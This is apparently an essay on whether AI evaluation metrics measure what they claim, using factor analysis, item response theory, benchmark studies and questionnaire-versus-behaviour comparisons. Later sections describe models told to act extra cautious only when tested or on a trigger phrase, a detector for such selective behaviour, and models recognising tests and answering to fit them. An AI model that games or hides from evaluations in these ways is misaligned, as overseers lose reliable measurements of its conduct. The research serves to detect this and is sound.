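A summary number can be useful even if nothing real corresponds to it. Shalizi ran a factor analysis of ten measurements of different car models, such as price, weight, length and horsepower. The first factor was roughly the size of the car, and together with a second it accounted for 83 per cent of the variation. A car's score on the first factor is enough to make a good guess at its weight and fuel consumption. But bolting lead into the boot raises the car's weight, and therefore its score, without adding any seats. The score is therefore a good predictor for cars as manufacturers build them, but a bad one once a car has been altered to raise it.

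Shalizi grants that IQ predicts college grades and salaries. He adds that a score combining IQ, physical fitness and good looks would probably predict success in life even better, but that nobody would think this combined score was a single cause.

Sühr and colleagues largely accept a similar defence of benchmarks. When researchers rebuilt the test sets of two well-known image-recognition benchmarks, the models' accuracy changed considerably but their ranking stayed the same. A ranking that holds up on new data is valuable whether or not accuracy measures some deeper ability. Sühr and colleagues add that such rankings are stable only among models with the same training data. Language-model developers all use different data, so anyone who relies on a ranking of their models for a new task has to check that it holds there.

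Users of a general factor or capability index can say that, among models like those in the data, higher scores have usually gone with better results on other tests of the same kind. They can use the index to choose which models to try first. But this correlation doesn't show that the index is the reason for the results, or that training that raises it will improve skills outside the tests. It also gives no grounds to expect the same prediction to hold for a very different kind of system, or for a person with the same score.

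The same rule applies to personality scores. Suppose a company finds that, among 40 chatbots, those with higher agreeableness scores get fewer customer complaints. It can use the questionnaire to shortlist the next chatbot without settling whether chatbots have personalities. But it has to keep the same questionnaire items, since different ones could reverse the ranking, and it should check whether the scores still predict complaints whenever developers change how they train their models. If the shortlisted chatbot turns out to be rude, the prediction failed, and the company shouldn't tell customers that the chatbot is really agreeable despite its behaviour.

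## Testing whether a metric tracks the property it names

A company that shortlists chatbots by agreeableness score can check the score against customer complaints, but most evaluators have no trusted measure of the property to compare their scores with. In 1955 the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed a way to check a test in this situation, starting from a theory of how the property relates to other things we can observe. Each relation gives a prediction about the test scores that can turn out to be wrong.

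Suppose the theory is that models defer to users because training rewarded replies that people liked. A sycophancy score should then rise when users state an opinion and rise further after more training of that kind, but stay the same when someone reverses the answer options. If a prediction fails, the test, the theory or the experiment may be wrong, and further experiments are needed to find out which.

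### Five kinds of evidence

HarmBench, a benchmark of about 400 harmful requests, can illustrate the main kinds of evidence. An evaluator might measure how well a model recognises and declines harmful requests by the share of HarmBench requests it refuses.

*Content evidence* concerns whether the items match the definition. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 199 of the benchmark's usable items are direct requests, 99 place the request in a longer scenario, and 100 ask for copyrighted text. If "harmful" means dangerous to people, the copyright items, a quarter of the benchmark, don't match the definition.

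A metric has *convergent evidence* when it agrees with other measures of the same property. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, ran up to 192 models on eight safety benchmarks. Models' abilities on HarmBench correlated at 0.89 with their abilities on SORRY-Bench, another set of harmful requests.

*Discriminant evidence* comes from a lack of correlation with measures of different properties. HarmBench does worse on this test, because models with high scores on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench tended to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless requests that look harmful (correlations from −0.67 to −0.77). A high HarmBench score may therefore partly reflect a tendency to refuse anything that looks suspicious.

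*Predictive evidence* comes from behaviour outside the test. An evaluator could check whether models with higher HarmBench scores give less help to malicious users after release.

*Consequential evidence* concerns what happens when people act on the score. A buyer who always picks the model with the highest HarmBench score will tend to get one that refuses more requests from legitimate customers.

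Some researchers don't count consequences as evidence about validity. Stewart and colleagues use psychologist Denny Borsboom's stricter definition, under which a test is valid for a property if the property exists and differences in it cause differences in the results. On this view, the lost customers are a reason not to use HarmBench in that way, but losing them isn't evidence about what it measures. Borsboom's definition also means correlations alone can't establish validity.

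### Two behaviours, two methods

In 1959 Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed measuring at least two properties by at least two methods and comparing all the correlations in a table, which they called a *multitrait-multimethod matrix*. The example below uses invented correlations for flattery and excessive caution in 40 imaginary models. One method is a questionnaire that each model answers about its own behaviour, and the other is a count of how often it shows each behaviour in conversations.

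| Scores compared | Questionnaire works | Questionnaire measures mostly itself |
|---|---|---|
| Flattery: questionnaire and conduct | 0.62 | 0.08 |
| Caution: questionnaire and conduct | 0.58 | 0.12 |
| Flattery and caution, both by questionnaire | 0.24 | 0.71 |
| Flattery and caution, both by conduct | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Flattery by questionnaire, caution by conduct | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Caution by questionnaire, flattery by conduct | 0.02 | 0.06 |

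In the first column, the two methods' scores for the same behaviour agree, and much more closely than scores for different behaviours do. That pattern supports the questionnaire. In the second column, the questionnaire hardly predicts conduct, but its two scores rise and fall together. Something about answering questionnaires must be driving both scores, such as the tendency, found in the 56-model study, to agree with every statement.

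A simple model puts numbers on this. Suppose each score is the sum of the behaviour, an effect of the method and random noise, and that these are all independent. Let t be the share of a score's variance that comes from the behaviour and m the share that comes from the method. Then

correlation for one behaviour across two methods = √(t₁ · t₂),

correlation for two behaviours by one method = m.

Suppose the behaviour accounts for half the variance in the conduct scores. The average correlation of 0.60 in the first column then implies that the behaviour accounts for 0.60²/0.5, or 72 per cent, of the variance in the questionnaire scores. In the second column, the behaviour accounts for 0.10²/0.5, or 2 per cent, and the method accounts for 71 per cent.

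Two other patterns are easy to misread. If all six correlations are high, one broad property, such as model size, may explain them all. If all six are low, the methods may have nothing in common. Low correlations between different traits are informative only when the correlations for the same trait are high. *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (2026) reports low correlations of both kinds for psychological profiles from two text-analysis tools. The same trait correlated at only 0.06 on average across the tools, and different traits had similarly low correlations. The paper interprets the low correlations between different traits as a sign that neither tool confuses one trait with another, but two random number generators would produce the same pattern.

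### Questionnaires compared with conduct

Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, came close to this design. Earlier questionnaires might have failed because their items were about human life, so Contreras wrote 300 items about things language models do, such as adding unrequested disclaimers. Each of 25 models answered every item 30 times. The answers fell into five groups, including guardedness (refusing ambiguous requests) and verbosity, with internal consistency (Cronbach's alpha) of at least 0.93.

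The models also wrote 2,500 replies to ordinary prompts. Judge models rated every reply for the same five traits, and 151 people rated a sample of 300. The people and the judges agreed moderately about which models showed more of each trait, with an average correlation of 0.51. The questionnaire's average correlation with the human ratings was 0.09 (95 per cent interval −0.07 to 0.18).

Noise in the human ratings can't explain such a low figure. Contreras calculated that, given how reliable those ratings were, a perfect questionnaire would have correlated with them at between 0.55 and 0.78, depending on the trait. Guardedness is the clearest failure. People and judges agreed on it at 0.63, but the models' own descriptions correlated with the human ratings at −0.14. Verbosity had the highest correlation, 0.40, but with 25 models the interval included zero. Self-described verbosity also barely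 predicted the number of words a model wrote (0.12).

For responsiveness, roughly how well a model engages with and adapts to the user, the questionnaire correlated at 0.53 with the judge models' ratings but only at 0.18 with people's. A developer who had checked it only against judge models would have concluded that it worked. The difference is only just statistically significant, and it is one of several that Contreras could have tested. Still, judge models could plausibly mislead developers in this way, because they are the same kind of system as the models being tested and have similar training.

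Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) ran a similar comparison with established human tests in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, presented at the EACL language-processing conference in March 2026. They gave 17 models questionnaires on sexism, racism and moral values, and first checked reliability. When they reworded the items, most models repeated their original answers about as often as 144 people did. Changing the final punctuation mark also made little difference. Reversing the order of the options reduced consistency much more. Qwen 2.5 7B kept only 19 per cent of its answers on the sexism test, close to the one in six that random answers would produce. Jung and colleagues rate reliability as moderate overall.

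The questionnaires also correlated with each other as psychologists would expect. Models with higher sexism scores had higher racism scores (0.47), those that valued authority scored higher on benevolent sexism (0.43), and those that valued fairness scored lower on hostile sexism (−0.37). Jung and colleagues take this as convergent evidence, but it is weak. A habit of giving socially approved answers could produce all three correlations, since each is between two questionnaires. And with 17 models, a correlation has to reach about 0.48 before it is unlikely to be due to chance.

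Jung and colleagues then compared the scores with the models' behaviour. For sexism, the models wrote reference letters for 24 men and 24 women, and software compared how often stereotyped words appeared. For racism, the models recommended neighbourhoods to people who differed only in race. For morality, they gave advice on dilemmas. The correlations between questionnaire scores and the matching behaviour were weakly positive at best, and those for sexism and racism were negative, meaning that the models that scored as least prejudiced often behaved worst.

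Cronbach and Meehl's warning about failed predictions applies here, because the measures of behaviour have faults too. The published list of "communal" words, which count as stereotypically female, includes "her" and "him" but not "his". A letter that praises "her work" therefore scores as more stereotyped than an otherwise identical letter that praises "his work". In the housing task, the smallest model, Gemma 3 1B, showed almost no racial difference (0.01, compared with 3.21 for Qwen 2.5 72B). It may be less biased, or it may know too little about American cities to tell rich neighbourhoods from poor ones. If it knows too little, the task partly measures geographical knowledge, which would help explain why larger models looked worse on it. The study is good evidence that these questionnaires don't predict these behaviours, but weaker evidence about whether the questionnaires or the behavioural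 measures come closer to measuring prejudice.

### Checking benchmarks item by item

Correlations between total scores can't show which items cause a problem. *Multidimensional item response theory* works on single items, by extending the two-parameter model of test questions to several abilities. With two abilities,

log-odds of a correct answer = a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ − d.

The θ values are the tested model's abilities, the weights a₁ and a₂ show how much each ability helps on this item, and d sets the item's difficulty. If θ₁ is safety, θ₂ is reasoning, and the weights are 0.2 and 1.5, the item mostly measures reasoning, whatever its label. One more unit of reasoning multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 4.5, while one more unit of safety multiplies them by only 1.2.

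Ai2's *BenchMIRT*, which the American research institute published in September 2026, applies this method to 100 models and more than 34,000 questions from six reasoning benchmarks and ten safety benchmarks. The software didn't know which benchmark was which, but it found two main dimensions, and these matched reasoning and safety. Most benchmarks lined up with the dimension their developers intended. Two well-known safety tests did not:

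- BBQ tests whether models rely on social stereotypes, but its scores followed reasoning much more than safety. One item, about a grandfather and grandson trying to book an Uber, requires the model to keep track of who did what. A model can fail it through confusion rather than prejudice.
- WMDP tests knowledge that could help someone build weapons or attack computers, and the safety suite counts a refusal or a wrong answer as a success. Its scores also followed reasoning more than safety, but in reverse, so models that reasoned better scored as less safe. A developer could raise this safety score just by making a model less able.

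Ai2 adds that such results don't necessarily mean a benchmark is flawed, because its score may combine several signals. The number of dimensions also depends on the choice of benchmarks. Analysing reasoning and safety benchmarks together is likely to produce a reasoning dimension and a safety dimension, but this doesn't establish whether safety is one property.

Stewart and colleagues tested that on HarmBench alone, with 81 language models. They hid a fifth of the results and compared how well different item response models predicted them. The figures below are log-losses, and the last column converts each into the probability that the item response model typically gave the actual result.

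| Assumed structure | Log-loss | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| One ability | 0.470 | 63% |
| One ability, with a minimum pass rate for each item | 0.322 | 72% |
| Three abilities: direct, contextual and copyright requests | 0.258 | 77% |
| Seven abilities, one for each subject | 0.255 | 77% |

They conclude that HarmBench doesn't measure a single tendency to refuse harmful requests. The table supports this, but less strongly than comparing its first and last rows would suggest. Keeping one ability and giving each item a minimum pass rate produces about 70 per cent of the improvement seen in going from one ability to three, so much of the first model's failure came from the shape of its curve. The remaining improvement is much larger than the variation between repeated tests. Ai2's results also support the conclusion, because HarmBench's copyright questions were much less closely related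 to safety than its other questions.

Across eight benchmarks, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that one factor explained 47 per cent of the differences between models and three explained 77 per cent. They named the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. The three groups of benchmarks also differ in how they score replies, which raises Campbell and Fiske's question of whether the factors reflect the scoring methods rather than the properties they are named after.

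| Factor | Benchmarks | Scoring method |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AHB, OR-Bench-Hard | Language models as judges |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer | A text-comparison program; a classifier |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC | Search for set phrases |

AdvBench and Health-ORSC might group together because both involve contextual harm, or because both give higher scores to models that use stock phrases. Do-Not-Answer is also a set of harmful requests, but it oddly groups with a test of truthfulness, on a factor almost unrelated to refusal strictness (0.01). Scoring the same replies with every method would show how much of the factor structure comes from the judges.

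### Is the hidden property just size?

A factor that predicts many scores may reflect something the evaluator could have looked up, such as model size. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a master's thesis at the University of Oxford, studied 4,395 models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard. An ordinary factor model found one dominant factor that accounted for 72 per cent of the shared variance. The number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) alone accounted for nearly half the variation in this factor.

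In Kearns's alternative, the *structured capabilities model*, a language model's size influences its capabilities, much as scaling laws predict performance from size. Those capabilities then influence its scores with some error, as in a factor model. Kearns's model replaces the dominant factor with three, which account for 41, 36 and 14 per cent of the shared variance. The largest covers simple counting and parsing, the second reasoning and common sense, and the third tasks that need many steps.

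Kearns left out one task at a time and tried to predict the best models' scores on it. The average squared error was 1.156 for structured capabilities, 1.473 for a scaling-law method that summarises past scores, and 3.561 for size alone. The gap between the first two isn't statistically significant, and about 70 per cent of it comes from a single task about the order of events in time.

Kearns concludes that including size removes an illusory general capability, but another result in the thesis counts against this. When Kearns converted the scores to log-odds and fitted a factor model without size, the three factors were almost the same as with size included, at 41, 37 and 14 per cent. The conversion therefore seems to have removed the dominant factor, and adding size changed little. All three factors still correlate with size in both versions, so the results support Kearns's warning about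 size more than the proposed remedy of including it in the model.

Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 4,000 models on the same leaderboard and found that some items remain related even after accounting for ability, which also breaks an assumption behind many such analyses. These items give less independent evidence than the same number of unrelated items would.

### Changes that shouldn't matter

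All the evidence so far comes from comparing models as they are. Evaluators can also run experiments. The simplest is to change something irrelevant to the property and check whether the score stays the same.

Tosato, Helbling and colleagues, in *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, gave personality questionnaires to 25 open models in 250 question orders and with 100 paraphrases of each question. They turned off random sampling for most of the experiments, so differences in the answers came from the changes to the questions. Larger models answered more consistently, but even those with over 400 billion parameters had standard deviations above 0.3 on individual questions with a five-point scale. Reasoning before answering usually made answers less consistent, and keeping earlier questions in the conversation did the same for small models. Rewriting the questions to suit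 language models didn't help.

Whether 0.3 is too much depends on how far apart the models are. If V_b is the variance between models and V_w is the variance between wordings, and an evaluator averages over k wordings, the reliability of the comparison is

V_b / (V_b + V_w/k).

If scores have a standard deviation of 0.5 between models and 0.3 between wordings, one wording gives a reliability of 0.74, and the average of five gives 0.93. If the standard deviation between models is only 0.1, these reliabilities fall to 0.10 and 0.36. Averaging over questions also helps, so a trait score is more reliable than any single answer.

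Averaging scores across different wordings of a prompt can't remove an error that all the wordings share. *What Does Your Benchmark Really Measure?* (2025) reports that sensitivity to small changes in prompts makes benchmarks systematically overestimate or underestimate performance, even for strong models such as GPT-4.1.

Models with the same amount of a property should also score alike on the metric, whichever company developed them. Stewart and colleagues matched 21 OpenAI models and 11 Anthropic models on overall refusal ability, but some HarmBench items still favoured one developer's models. Most of these differences disappeared when the researchers matched the models separately on refusal of direct, contextual and copyright requests. The single overall score may have hidden different strengths in the two developers' models, though real differences on particular subjects could also play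 a part.

The property's definition must specify in advance which changes to the input are irrelevant. The order of answer options is almost always irrelevant, but conversation history may matter. If a model gives in more easily after an hour of friendly talk, a sycophancy metric should reflect that.

### Changing the property on purpose

A metric that never changes would pass all of those tests. The opposite experiment is to change the property by a known amount and check whether the metric changes with it. This also comes closest to meeting Borsboom's definition, because it tests whether the property causes changes in the metric rather than only whether the two are correlated.

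In a hypothetical test, an evaluator trains copies of one model on different mixtures of plain and flattering replies, then has people count how often each copy flatters. The evaluator then checks how closely two metrics match the human counts.

| Flattering replies in training | Flattery counted by people | Metric A | Metric B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 12% | 30% |
| 25% | 25% | 26% | 31% |
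| 50% | 45% | 44% | 29% |
| 75% | 70% | 68% | 52% |

Metric A tracks the change closely. Metric B detects only extreme flattery, so a developer using it to compare ordinary chatbots would see no difference between rates of 10 and 45 per cent. The human count is needed because the share of flattering training data isn't the same as the share of flattering behaviour.

The evaluator should also check that scores for other properties don't change, but a change is hard to interpret. If training on flattery raises a dishonesty score, the dishonesty test may be measuring flattery, or the model may have become less honest. Tosato and colleagues cite work by Betley and colleagues in which training on insecure code made models malicious on unrelated subjects.

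Romero-Alvarado and colleagues checked their propensity scales by telling models how to behave, which takes fewer resources than training them. This is a weak test of a questionnaire, because a model can follow the instruction when describing itself but ignore it in other tasks. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) found that giving models a persona did not reliably change how they behaved on four tasks.

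Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used instructions in a more demanding way, to see whether they could catch a model that behaves unusually well during a test. They told models that they were under evaluation and should be as cautious as possible. Some did this on every HarmBench item, some only on their weakest category of harm, and some only when a trigger phrase appeared. The detector looks for answer patterns that don't fit together. If P_i is the chance that a model of this ability passes item i, and x_i is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, it calculates

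l = Σ [ x_i ln P_i + (1 − x_i) ln(1 − P_i) ], summed over the items,

and compares l with the value expected for that ability. A model that refuses very tempting requests but complies with obvious ones gets an unusually low l.

With the threshold set to flag 10 per cent of ordinary models, the detector caught at least 80 per cent of the selective cases. Models that were extra cautious on every item looked like genuinely cautious models, so catching them required an earlier score for comparison. If 50 of 1,000 models were selectively misleading their evaluators, the detector would catch about 40 of them and also flag 95 ordinary ones. The detector is useful for choosing which models to examine further, though a model that hid its behaviour more skilfully might produce a normal-looking pattern.

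### When a model recognises the test

A model can also spoil a test without being instructed to, if it works out what the test is for and answers to fit. Choi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Established Psychometric vs. Ecologically Valid Questionnaires*, measured how easy this is. They gave ten models two standard questionnaires about values and a newer set called Value Portrait. Each Value Portrait item pairs a real question sent to a chatbot or an advice column with a possible reply, and the model has to say how closely the reply matches its own thinking.

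Choi and colleagues asked the models which of ten values each item measured. The models answered correctly for 89 and 95 per cent of the standard items but only 19.9 per cent of the realistic ones. Guessing would give about 10 per cent. The models' answers to items about the same value were also more consistent on the standard questionnaires, with average correlations of 0.44 and 0.49, compared with 0.22 on the realistic items. Choi and colleagues suggest that models recognise the value and answer accordingly, which makes them look as if they have stable values.

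The two kinds of questionnaire often produced different profiles. For the longer values questionnaire, the correlation between a model's two rankings of the ten values ranged from −0.08 to 0.91. For personality traits, most correlations were low.

The lower consistency may have causes other than recognition. Value Portrait linked an item to a value when the two correlated above 0.3 in the answers of 46 people. With 520 items and ten values, chance alone would produce roughly 110 such links, so some items may not measure the value they are labelled with. The realistic items are also still self-description, because the model rates a reply instead of writing one.

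A test with personas raises the same difficulty. On the standard questionnaires, models playing villains such as Lord Voldemort scored higher on power and lower on kindness than models playing heroes, as expected. On Value Portrait, the heroes scored higher on everything, including power and neuroticism. Choi and colleagues conclude that the models could give a villain's expected answers on a familiar test but couldn't stay in character in real situations. But a model playing Voldemort might also rate almost any sensible advice "not like me at all", which would lower all its scores.

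Evaluators can test directly whether a model recognises that it is being evaluated by writing each scenario in two versions, one that looks like a test and one that looks like ordinary use, and comparing the model's behaviour. If it flatters in 5 per cent of the obvious tests and 20 per cent of the natural conversations, the lower figure is a poor guide to what users will see. The two versions have to be equally difficult, or difficulty could explain the difference instead of recognition. Records of real use almost entirely avoid the problem of recognition, but evaluators can't control what users ask.

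### A protocol

These tests work best in an order that puts the cheap and decisive ones first. For a sycophancy metric, the order might be:

1. Define the behaviour, the population of conversations, and the claim the score should support. State which results would count against it.
2. Ask people who didn't write the items whether they match the definition, and remove those that don't.
3. Repeat the test with new runs, wordings, option orders and judges. If these move the score as much as switching models does, fix the test before going further.
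4. Compare the score with a measure that works differently, such as human counts of flattery in real conversations. Include neighbouring properties, such as politeness, along with general capability and model size.
5. Train or instruct copies of a model to flatter more and less, confirm the change by another method, and check that the score follows.
6. Compare obvious tests with natural-looking ones.
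7. Predict behaviour in conversations that played no part in building the metric, and write down the prediction before looking.
8. Publish the range of use: which models, languages, kinds of conversation and decisions the evidence covers, and what would require a new check.

Many metrics won't get through all eight steps, and some don't need to. The first three are enough for a team that only wants to know whether last night's update changed the refusal rate, but a regulator comparing companies needs all eight.

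A sound result most easily turns into an unsupported claim at the last step. The biochemist Steph Batalis gives an example in *What Did We Actually Measure?* (2026). A model that finds errors planted in published laboratory protocols may not be able to help someone whose experiment has failed. The evaluation can be well designed for the first task and still provide little evidence about the second. A metric can also stop being useful when a new generation of models scores near its maximum. On three of the four refusal tests that Stewart and colleagues examined, models already passed between 92 and 94 per cent of items on average, which leaves little room to tell them apart.

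### Without an outside standard

One could object that this protocol has no independent standard to check a metric against. The fourth step compares a questionnaire with human ratings, but people disagree about sycophancy too. If the questionnaire and the raters conflict, an evaluator who trusts the raters can't show that they are right.

Thermometer makers faced the same circular problem, and other sciences have escaped it by checking whether methods with little in common agree. In 1913 the French physicist Jean Perrin compared about a dozen ways of estimating how many molecules a standard quantity of gas contains, including methods based on the motion of tiny grains in water, the blue of the sky and radioactive decay. The estimates all fell between about 6 and 7.5 × 10²³. Any one method could have been wrong, but it was hard to see how such different errors could have produced nearly the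 same number.

This reply depends on the methods being independent, and independence is harder to arrange for language models. A questionnaire, a judge model and a set of synthetic conversations may all inherit the same biases from similar training data. Human counts, records of real use and deliberate changes to a model are more useful because they go wrong in different ways. Perrin also had a theory that predicted all his methods should give the same number, while no theory of sycophancy yet predicts how often a model that abandons correct answers should also flatter people in a quarrel.

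If good measures of "sycophancy" still rank models differently after evaluators have checked the measures for faults, the most likely explanation is that the word covers several properties. Evaluators can then name each property separately and test the metrics again.
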